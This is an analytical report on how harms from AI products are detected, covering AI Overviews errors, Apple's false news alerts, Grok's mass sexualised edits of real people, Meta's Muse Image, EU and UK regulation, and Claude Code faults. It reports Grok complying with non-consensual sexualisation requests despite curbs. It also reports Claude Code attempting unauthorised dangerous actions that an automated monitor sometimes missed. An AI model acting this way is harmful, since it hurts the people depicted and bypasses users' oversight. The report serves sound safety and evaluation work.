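
### Errors that users don't recognise

The most famous errors in AI summaries, such as the advice to put glue on pizza, are ones people can see are wrong. But someone who searches for the normal range of a liver test usually doesn't know it, so they may not notice if the summary gets it wrong.

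If 1,000 people saw the advice to put glue on pizza, 90% realised it was wrong, and 5% of those reported it, Google would receive 45 reports. If a million people saw a misleading range for liver test results, one in 10,000 recognised the problem, and 5% of those reported it, Google would receive five. A company that ranks problems by the number of complaints would fix the glue advice first. As it fixes the errors people report, more of the remaining errors are plausible ones, so complaints can fall much faster than errors.

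Users could find more mistakes by checking the sources, but they rarely do. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making people more satisfied, although Google had reported higher satisfaction at the launch. Checking doesn't always help, because the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers in Oumi's February test, up from 37% in October. Oumi used an AI model to make these judgements, and Agnoli and colleagues found that Oumi's checking model tends to miss support that human readers can see, so the real figures may be lower.

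Experts who check a sample of answers can find errors that users accept. The Guardian did this with a small number of searches, and Google could do it continuously, with far more searches and records of which answers people saw.

### Apple's false news alerts

Apple's iPhone notification summaries condense several alerts from one app into a single sentence. In December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary of its news contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Another summary under the BBC's logo named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before he had played it, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Willison (2024) describes a third, which turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

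The BBC could recognise the error because it knew what it had written. Readers had less information, and those who found out that the alert was false might well have blamed the BBC. Willison understands that the summaries come from a small model running on the phone. If so, Apple may have had no record of the false alerts until people sent it screenshots.

Apple didn't reply until January 2025, when it promised an update that would make clearer when AI had written a summary. Critics said this wasn't enough. Later that month Apple switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its next software update (BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). It kept summaries for other apps but italicized them. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, said the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of a false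 headline, a standard that no language model or newspaper could meet.

Apple's partial rollback was better designed than Google's removal of summaries for two searches. Apple switched off a whole category of summaries, which also protected readers from mistakes that nobody had yet reported. Readers lost some accurate summaries, but they could still read the original headlines.

Apple brought back summaries for news in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26, and released them to the public that autumn. Users can now accept or refuse them separately for news and entertainment apps. Those summaries appear in italics with the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users can flag a concern. A month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s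 new* found no new controversy. The writer couldn't recall a single error on his own phone, where he used to notice about one a week.

That is encouraging, but he could count only the errors he noticed, and he found that Apple had said little about what it had changed. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports an outside test of the model that runs on the phone. When given 900 ambiguous social situations to summarise, the model made connections the text didn't support 15% of the time, and 72% of those connections followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of its size made unsupported connections in 6% of cases. The researchers chose ambiguous texts, so real news should produce fewer such errors. But readers are unlikely to report a summary that attributes something to the wrong person, because it sounds normal.

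### What a "beta" label tells users

"Beta" used to mean unfinished software that volunteers tried before everyone else. The people who tested iOS 26 in July 2025 were such volunteers. But Apple also called the summaries themselves "beta", as Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* notes, at least seven months after ordinary customers had begun receiving them. Users can infer from such a label that the company expects mistakes, but not how many to expect or which summaries are wrong.

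Google puts the same warning, "AI responses may include mistakes", under its overviews whether the subject is pizza or cancer, so it doesn't help readers tell which ones are wrong. If 91 overviews in 100 are right, a reader who ignores the warning will believe nine false answers, and one who distrusts every overview because of it will reject 91 true ones.

Apple's warning for news is more useful because it describes the specific fault: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Readers can check a summary by opening the article, though this removes much of the point of having a summary. The warning appears during setup, and iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* found no explicit warning after that. The note on each alert identifies it as written by AI but doesn't mention that it may be wrong. According to AppleInsider, news and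 entertainment is the only category with a warning, although a bad summary of a message from a relative could also do harm.

Labels work best for people who have chosen to try something new. Google's users didn't choose overviews, and *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no control over how the summaries appear. Some may not know that AI wrote them. In October 2026, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the "AI Overview" heading had disappeared from some results on desktop computers, though it remained on phones. A patient also won't see the label if their daughter looks up the liver range and reads it to them over the phone.

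On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated pictures from its satellite and aerial images. Reporters from the news agency AFP used it to fake a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*). Google said the pictures carried a digital watermark, but people can't see it, so it wouldn't warn someone who came across a fake on social media. Researchers who use satellite images to check claims about wars protested, and Google withdrew the tool in less than a day (Bonifacic, 2026, *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*). AFP needed only a few prompts to expose the danger, and Google's staff could have tried them before the launch.

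## Image tools that harmed people who never used them: Grok and Muse Image

A tool that alters pictures of people can harm someone who has never used it and may not know it exists. Starting in late December 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the clothes from photographs of real people. In July 2026, Meta's Muse Image let anyone generate pictures of adults who had public Instagram accounts and hadn't opted out.

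### Why an A/B test would show no harm

User ratings are little help in detecting harm from such tools, because the person who rates the picture is the one who asked for it. Measuring everybody's wellbeing in an A/B test wouldn't reliably detect the harm either, because the tool's victims can be in both groups.

Suppose a platform with 100 million users gives an image tool to 1 million of them, chosen at random, and they make degrading pictures of 50,000 other users. If they choose targets regardless of who has the tool, about 500 targets will be in the test group and 49,500 in the control group. That is 0.05% of each group, so the measured effect of the tool is zero. If there were twice as much abuse, both figures would double and the groups would still show no difference. The comparison would also leave out victims who don't have an account.

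Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that giving the tool to one person changes what happens to another. The company could avoid it by randomising the people in the photographs, so that the tool refused to alter pictures of half of them. But it would then leave the other half open to abuse to measure the harm, and none of them would have agreed to take part.

Engagement figures can make the abuse look like a success. On 6 January 2026 Nikita Bier, head of product at Musk's social network X, wrote that a surge of traffic over four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, point out that Bier didn't mention the images. The surge happened during the same days as the abuse, though nobody outside X knows how much of the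 traffic came from the images.

### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok has a public account on X. Users could ask it to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly. According to Holyrood, the feature launched on 29 December 2025. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Some of the women were celebrities and others appeared to be ordinary X users. On 5 January, one of the women wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself.

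News outlets reported the abuse within days. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs. A chatbot runs that account, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing. X put the responsibility on its users. Its spokesperson told TechSpot that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

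The number of images depended heavily on the product, even though users chose what to ask for. It rose fourteenfold once the feature was free, public and promoted by the company's owner, and fell sharply when X began to charge. People's intentions are very unlikely to have changed that much within two weeks.

### How many images there were

Three outside groups estimated the scale by collecting what Grok had posted. Bouchaud examined images for the research group AI Forensics, which published the results as *Grok Unleashed* on 5 January. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed a random sample.

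| Estimate | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

The shares differ partly because the definitions of "sexualised" differ. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, including men. Conger and colleagues' estimate, which they call conservative, is 1.8 million images of women in nine days, while CCDH's is about 3 million images in eleven days.

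CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Its published totals imply that Grok produced about 4.6 million images in the period, so each sampled image represents about 230, and the 101 images represent roughly 23,000. Because of sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all of these images as child sexual abuse material, which may go too far because CCDH's definition includes swimwear and the legal one is narrower.

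None of the estimates shows how many people Grok's users harmed. CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the prompts and could not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people will have asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk apparently did, and some victims will appear in many images. The estimates also leave out images made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Still, all three methods put the sexualised share of the images Grok posted at about half, which anyone at X would have noticed after looking at twenty of them.

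### X's restrictions and what they left open

On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly. But Futurism noted that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, the function that had caused the outcry, and that the web version of Grok still produced explicit images for free.

X went further on 14 January, announcing that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app or website. They also did not apply to the Grok assistant built into X, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’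 Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*.

To test Grok after the new curbs, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person in the picture had not consented. According to dev.ua, Grok met 45 of 55 requests in the tests of 14 to 16 January, including 31 made with a warning that the person was vulnerable and 17 in which the reporter had written that the picture would be used to humiliate them. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reported that the chatbot was still producing such images.

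X had therefore restricted the part of the service that outsiders could watch. Researchers could count what Grok posted in public, but nobody outside the company could count what it made in private. There were signs that the private images were at least as bad. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, found that people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform.

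### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Meta launched the image generator Muse Image inside its chatbot, Meta AI, on 7 July 2026. Users could tag someone's public Instagram account in a request, and Muse Image would put that person's likeness in the picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, the people depicted received no notification, and they had to opt out if they didn't want strangers to use their photographs.

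A Meta spokesperson said in FOX 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026) that the tool excluded private accounts and users under 18. Meta also told Axios that the tool had safeguards against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. Nobody seems to have found abuse on a scale close to Grok's, though they had only three days to look. Most critics objected to the lack of consent, which content filters can't fix.

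The objections came from people with large audiences or professional reasons to protect their faces. The actor Hannah Einbinder told her Instagram followers that Meta had switched the feature on automatically. The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" for any use of a person's likeness, and the consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out. Allegra Spender, an Australian member of parliament, opted out and publicly explained why, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). Opting out may not have been reliable. The Free Press Journal describes one user's screen recording in which the setting kept turning back on, though one recording can't show how common the fault was.

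If Meta had waited for the opt-out figures, a low rate would mostly have shown how few people knew about the feature, because Meta didn't notify them. Suppose 5% of account holders had heard about it in its first three days and 40% of those had opted out. The overall opt-out rate would have been 2%, and Meta might have concluded that few people minded.

Meta withdrew the tagging feature on 10 July. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026), the company conceded that the feature had "missed the mark" and said it had intended to give people control over whether others could use their public content. Meta admitted that it had misjudged what people wanted, but not that it had wronged anyone. SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do".

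Android Authority's *Meta just killed Instagram's controversial AI feature after user backlash* (2026) makes clear that Meta kept the image model and scrapped only the use of public profiles as references. This was a reasonable choice, since the rest of Muse Image doesn't depend on strangers' accounts. But Meta does not appear to have said how many pictures people had made with the tagging feature, how many account holders appeared in them, or whether it would notify those account holders.

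### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Meta took three days from launch to withdrawal. X took ten days to put up a paywall and sixteen to announce a ban on revealing edits, and the ban covered only part of the service. By CCDH's average, about 2,100 sexualised images of children appeared each day. News reports were out by 3 January, and about 10,000 of these images may have appeared in the five days between then and the paywall.

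In both cases people outside the company raised the alarm. Grok's account posted its pictures publicly, so the women in them could find the images and researchers could count them. Critics of Muse Image had no such evidence, but they didn't need it because Meta stated on its help page that people could use others' content without those others being notified. Meta's critics also had more leverage. A union and a talent agency can embarrass a company that wants to work with celebrities, whereas a woman with a few hundred followers on X can only ask for a picture to be taken down. These advantages may explain Meta's speed as well as any difference in the two companies' attitudes to safety would.

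Rolling back an image tool does not help people whose pictures are already circulating. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, the image could still be opened through its direct link. Deleting that file would not remove copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere.

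Muse Image left the same problem on a smaller scale. Pictures made before someone opted out stayed up, according to Metricool's *Meta Launches Muse Image*. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that users could download the pictures and that it was unclear whether Meta would keep or delete existing ones. Meta puts an invisible watermark on the tool's output, which could in principle help it find the pictures on its own services, but it can't remove copies saved to someone's phone.

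Launching quickly and withdrawing quickly is a much worse policy for image tools than for changes to a chatbot's tone, because copies of the images can outlast the feature. The number of people harmed depends on everything users made before the withdrawal. A company can limit that number with a small staged rollout, but it can't reduce it to zero, since a single user can make a picture that harms someone for years.

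### Checks that needed no live users

The test that Reuters ran in January would have exposed Grok's main fault before launch, and one employee could have found it in an afternoon. Nine people made 55 requests using their own photographs, and Grok refused or failed only 10 requests (18%). If each request had the same chance of success, a tester who made three would have seen at least one sexualised picture more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.18³ ≈ 0.994).

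Reuters tested Grok in private chats after the scandal had broken, so the success rate it found isn't exactly that of the version X launched in December, though the launch version is unlikely to have been stricter. Testers who don't want to use their own pictures can use pictures of invented adults.

xAI could have screened pictures before Grok's account posted them, too. Conger and colleagues sorted half a million images with two existing AI models, and a company could run similar models on each picture before it goes out. Such a filter would make mistakes in both directions, blocking some holiday photographs and missing some abuse. A trial on prepared pictures would show how often, and the company could then decide whether the feature was fit to release.

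It is less clear that xAI would have acted on the results. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and "edginess". If she is right, discovering the risk was not the main obstacle to preventing harm. xAI had launched a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, and websites for making fake nudes of real people had existed for years. Companies can ignore the results of pre-launch tests, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about HH, but decision-makers who have seen those results can no longer say they didn't know.

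Meta could have foreseen the problem with Muse Image without running the model. A reviewer could have read the feature's description and listed everyone it affected: the user who makes the picture, the person in it, and people who might later mistake it for a photograph. The reviewer could then have written down what each of them had agreed to. The person in the picture had agreed to nothing, and the design gave them no way of finding out that the picture existed. Meta could then have asked a few hundred Instagram users whether they wanted strangers to be able to make such pictures of them, or asked SAG-AFTRA, which gave its view within two days of the launch.

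Reviewers can list the people who are obviously affected and still miss a use that nobody has thought of, and surveys record what people say about a feature they haven't experienced. These limits matter little in these two cases, because the harmful use of Grok was already notorious and people objected to Muse Image's default setting.

### The European duty to assess risks before launch

European law already required something like these checks. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce "systemic" risks from their services. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious damage to physical or mental wellbeing, so the duty covers harm to people who don't use the product. The platforms must report on these risks every year, and they must assess a new function before deploying it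 if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a case against X on this basis. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) sets out two questions about Grok: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it prepared a special risk report on those functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. The Commission had asked X for information about Grok in September 2025 and had fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of the DSA, according to IT-Online.

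Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X acknowledged that people who spread child sexual abuse material work hard to evade controls, but still classed the material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Grok's account edits pictures posted on X and publishes the results there, so it would be hard for X to argue that the chatbot is a separate service, even though another part of Musk's business made it.

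The case also shows a weakness in the duty. The platform decides, at least at first, which functions are critical, and it doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch. If it leaves a function out, the regulator may learn of the omission only after people have been hurt. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared. Politis' *'X' Rated* explains that the Commission could end it by finding X in breach or by accepting commitments from the company.

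Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, moved faster at the start. It contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes Ofcom's plan to test the service in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could reach pornography without an age check. That fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had corrected it.

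Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law over Grok's images, and planned to give another update before the end of 2026. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But it has warned that British law limits what it can do about chatbots that aren't part of a social network (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). X's January restrictions did not cover Grok's standalone app, which Ofcom may find hard to regulate for the same reason.

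The British MP Jess Asato sued xAI in July 2026 over sexualised pictures and a violent video that users had made of her after she criticised Musk and Grok. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that she wants the court to order lasting technical safeguards. Her lawyers say it is the first case to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer. They also say Grok's internal instructions forbade helping with crimes but placed no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. If so, the court may have to decide whether xAI chose the behaviour that hurt her.

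### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems, often called nudification tools, that make sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. EU governments added it in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

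The text is in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company that offers an AI system breaks the ban in either of two situations:

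- the system is intended to produce such material
- the system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse

A person or business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms face lower limits (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

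The words "foreseeable and reproducible" give companies a strong reason to test before launch. If nine reporters can repeatedly get a forbidden result with ordinary requests, a company will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. It also says that the ban on child abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming, where national law allows it. Companies need that assurance because testing whether a model will produce illegal images risks creating them.

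The ban would probably still allow much of what Grok's users did. Its preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts are covered and nothing sexually explicit happens. A picture of a stranger in a bikini fits that description, and CCDH counted swimwear in its total of 3 million. No one has published the share of images that the ban would cover. The legal definition of child sexual abuse material centres on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs, so it may also exclude some of the pictures of children in swimwear. Other laws, including data protection law, may apply to pictures outside the ban.

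The ban wouldn't have stopped Muse Image's tagging feature either, as long as Meta's filters against sexual images worked. It covers only sexual images, whereas SAG-AFTRA and CAA want people to control any AI picture of themselves.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had yet to enforce the DSA against X. However, the DSA requires very large platforms to manage risk, while the ban also covers small apps with no social network attached. The ban's effect will depend on how reliable a safeguard must be to count as "adequate". The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027.

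## Claude Code: unannounced tests, faulty updates and a controlled safety trial

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands on the computer. Many users are professionals who work with it for hours a day, so they should notice a change in its behaviour sooner than most people would notice a change in a search summary. Anthropic says the team first relied on feedback from employees and outside users, then added evaluations, monitoring and A/B tests. In 2026 Anthropic also commissioned a safety trial with more than a thousand paid testers, which produced much better evidence about harm than its A/B tests or customer complaints.

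### The test that shortened plans

In plan mode, Claude Code proposes a plan for the user to approve or reject before it changes any code. In March 2026, a developer building a tool to display these plans found an A/B test of them in Claude Code's software. *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, the developer's complaint, describes four versions, each leaving out more than the last. The strictest limited plans to 40 lines and ruled out background information and paragraphs of prose. Anthropic logged each plan's length, which version the user had and whether the user approved the plan. The developer later removed these details from the complaint, so they call for some caution.

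Subscribers, some paying $200 a month, received no notice of the test and couldn't opt out. Two developers on the same team could get plans of different quality without knowing it. Besides raising a question of consent, such a test can mislead professionals. If their plans get worse, they may rewrite their instructions or blame the model when the cause is a random assignment they can't see.

Some developers prefer short plans, and an A/B test is a reasonable way to find out whether short plans work as well as long ones. But the approval rate would be a poor measure of that. Suppose a long plan mentions near the end that Claude Code will delete a database table, and the user objects. The same user might approve a shorter plan that omits that step. The approval rate would rise because users saw less to object to.

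This matters more for plans than for most other parts of the product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Some rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted. Even so, users seem to exercise far more judgement over plans than over single actions, and the test gave some users less information to judge by.

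A second unannounced test became public in April. The Decoder reports that the price tables on Anthropic's website temporarily stopped listing Claude Code as part of the cheaper Pro subscription. A support page that had covered the "Pro or Max plan" now mentioned only Max. After people raised this on X, Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, called it a "small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups" and said that existing subscribers weren't affected. But any customer could read the support page, so someone outside the 2% could have concluded that Pro no longer included Claude Code and decided not to subscribe. That would have misled the customer and distorted the test's comparison.

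### Three faults that looked like one

Customers had meanwhile been complaining for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Introduced | Change | What went wrong | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
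| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep messages short | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

In March, Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's default level of reasoning to shorten waits. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but they couldn't show which effect mattered more to customers. A message in the product explained the change. When customers complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default. Anthropic then restored the old one.

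The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which Anthropic called a "corner case". For some customers such sessions were normal. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A quick test starts a new session, so it can easily miss a fault that affects the heaviest users.

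Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce. One, on how messages queue, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays its reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers had. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks, and none of its evaluations showed a decline. The instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the system prompt.

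### How simultaneous changes hide one another

Two changes can each be harmless and still cause trouble together, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose 5% of coding tasks normally fail. Change A has no effect alone, and neither does change B, but 20% of tasks fail for users who have both. The company tests each change on a separate random 10% of users. In the group with change A, only one user in ten also has change B, so the failure rate is:

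0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

The test shows a rise of 1.5 percentage points, which a small experiment could easily miss. If the company then releases both changes to everyone, the rise is 15 points. One change can also hide the damage that another is doing, as happened with the deletion bug.

The dates made the complaints harder to interpret. From 26 March to 7 April, some customers could have had two of the faults at once. Between 10 and 16 April, the latest version had none of the three, so someone who complained that week may have been using an older version or had a poor result by chance. A developer who got a thin, hurried plan in March might also have been in the plan-mode test, which the post-mortem doesn't mention. Because each fault affected different users at different times, the reports together looked like a general decline.

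Anthropic began investigating in early March but said the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It had given almost the same explanation seven months earlier in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, after three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice those problems.

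A small holdout group on a fixed version, with no experiments running, would make such declines easier to see. It would show that customers were right about the decline, though not which change caused it.

### Finding a 3% drop

Anthropic found the fault in the system prompt through ablation, removing lines one at a time and measuring the effect of each. It also ran a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

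A drop that small is hard to tell from chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at a standard set of programming tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted, and the standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points. Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the set-ups with the most and the least resources differed by 6 points.

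With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one run of the old prompt and one run of the new has a margin of error of about 4.2 points either way. A real drop of 3 points could therefore look like a drop of 7 or a slight improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company needs to run each version several times:

runs of each version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 1.5² / 3² ≈ 4

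A company of Anthropic's size can afford four runs, but they help only if it has chosen an evaluation that the change affects. Anthropic didn't say in the post-mortem how many runs it made or how many evaluations showed no drop. If it ran twenty evaluations, one might well show a drop by chance. But the same evaluation showed a drop for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one customer, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem before editing towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The audit had no control group, and the post-mortem doesn't confirm all of its claims, though the symptoms fit the three faults. Laurenzo measured what the assistant did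 rather than whether people liked it, and a company could do the same continuously.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will now have a waiting period and a gradual rollout. This rule depends on someone recognising the risk beforehand. Anthropic saw the deletion of old reasoning as an efficiency improvement, so the rule might not be applied to a similar change.

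The company is also improving its automated code review. When it reran the review on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and a reviewer also has to avoid raising so many false alarms that people ignore them.

### What these faults imply about safety

These quality faults were in many ways easy to find. They annoyed users, many of whom knew how the tool had behaved a month before and could post examples that others could reproduce. Anthropic credits those users with allowing it to find and fix the problems, but the faults still lasted 34, 15 and 4 days.

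A safety fault would probably be harder to notice. Suppose an update doubled the share of sessions in which Claude Code destroyed something important, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. By the formula used earlier for rare harms, an A/B test would need about 235,000 sessions in each group to detect the change reliably. Nearly every customer would find the new version as good as the old one, and the few who lost data might blame their own careless instructions.

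Quality and safety problems can also overlap. The deletion bug left Claude without a record of why it had chosen its course of action. If it had earlier reasoned that a folder was in use and should be kept, losing that reasoning could lead to a harmful deletion. The post-mortem reports no such case, but its evaluations of coding quality would be poorly suited to detecting one.

### People against an automated check

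The evidence for auto mode differs because Anthropic named a danger in advance and tried to measure it. Claude Code used to ask for permission before most actions that could change something. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews these actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests and often stopped paying close attention. Auto mode's automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of ordinary staff use. Anthropic wrote then that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

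By August the approval rate was 97%, and Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, recruited and paid through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was about. Partway through, each tester saw one permission request whose text the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The researchers then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

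Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which they disagreed, from which the remaining figures follow:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed. They also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

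The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a doubtful estimate of how real customers behave. Still, even people six times as vigilant would have stopped only about 81% of the commands, so the test conditions probably don't fully explain why testers missed obvious dangers.

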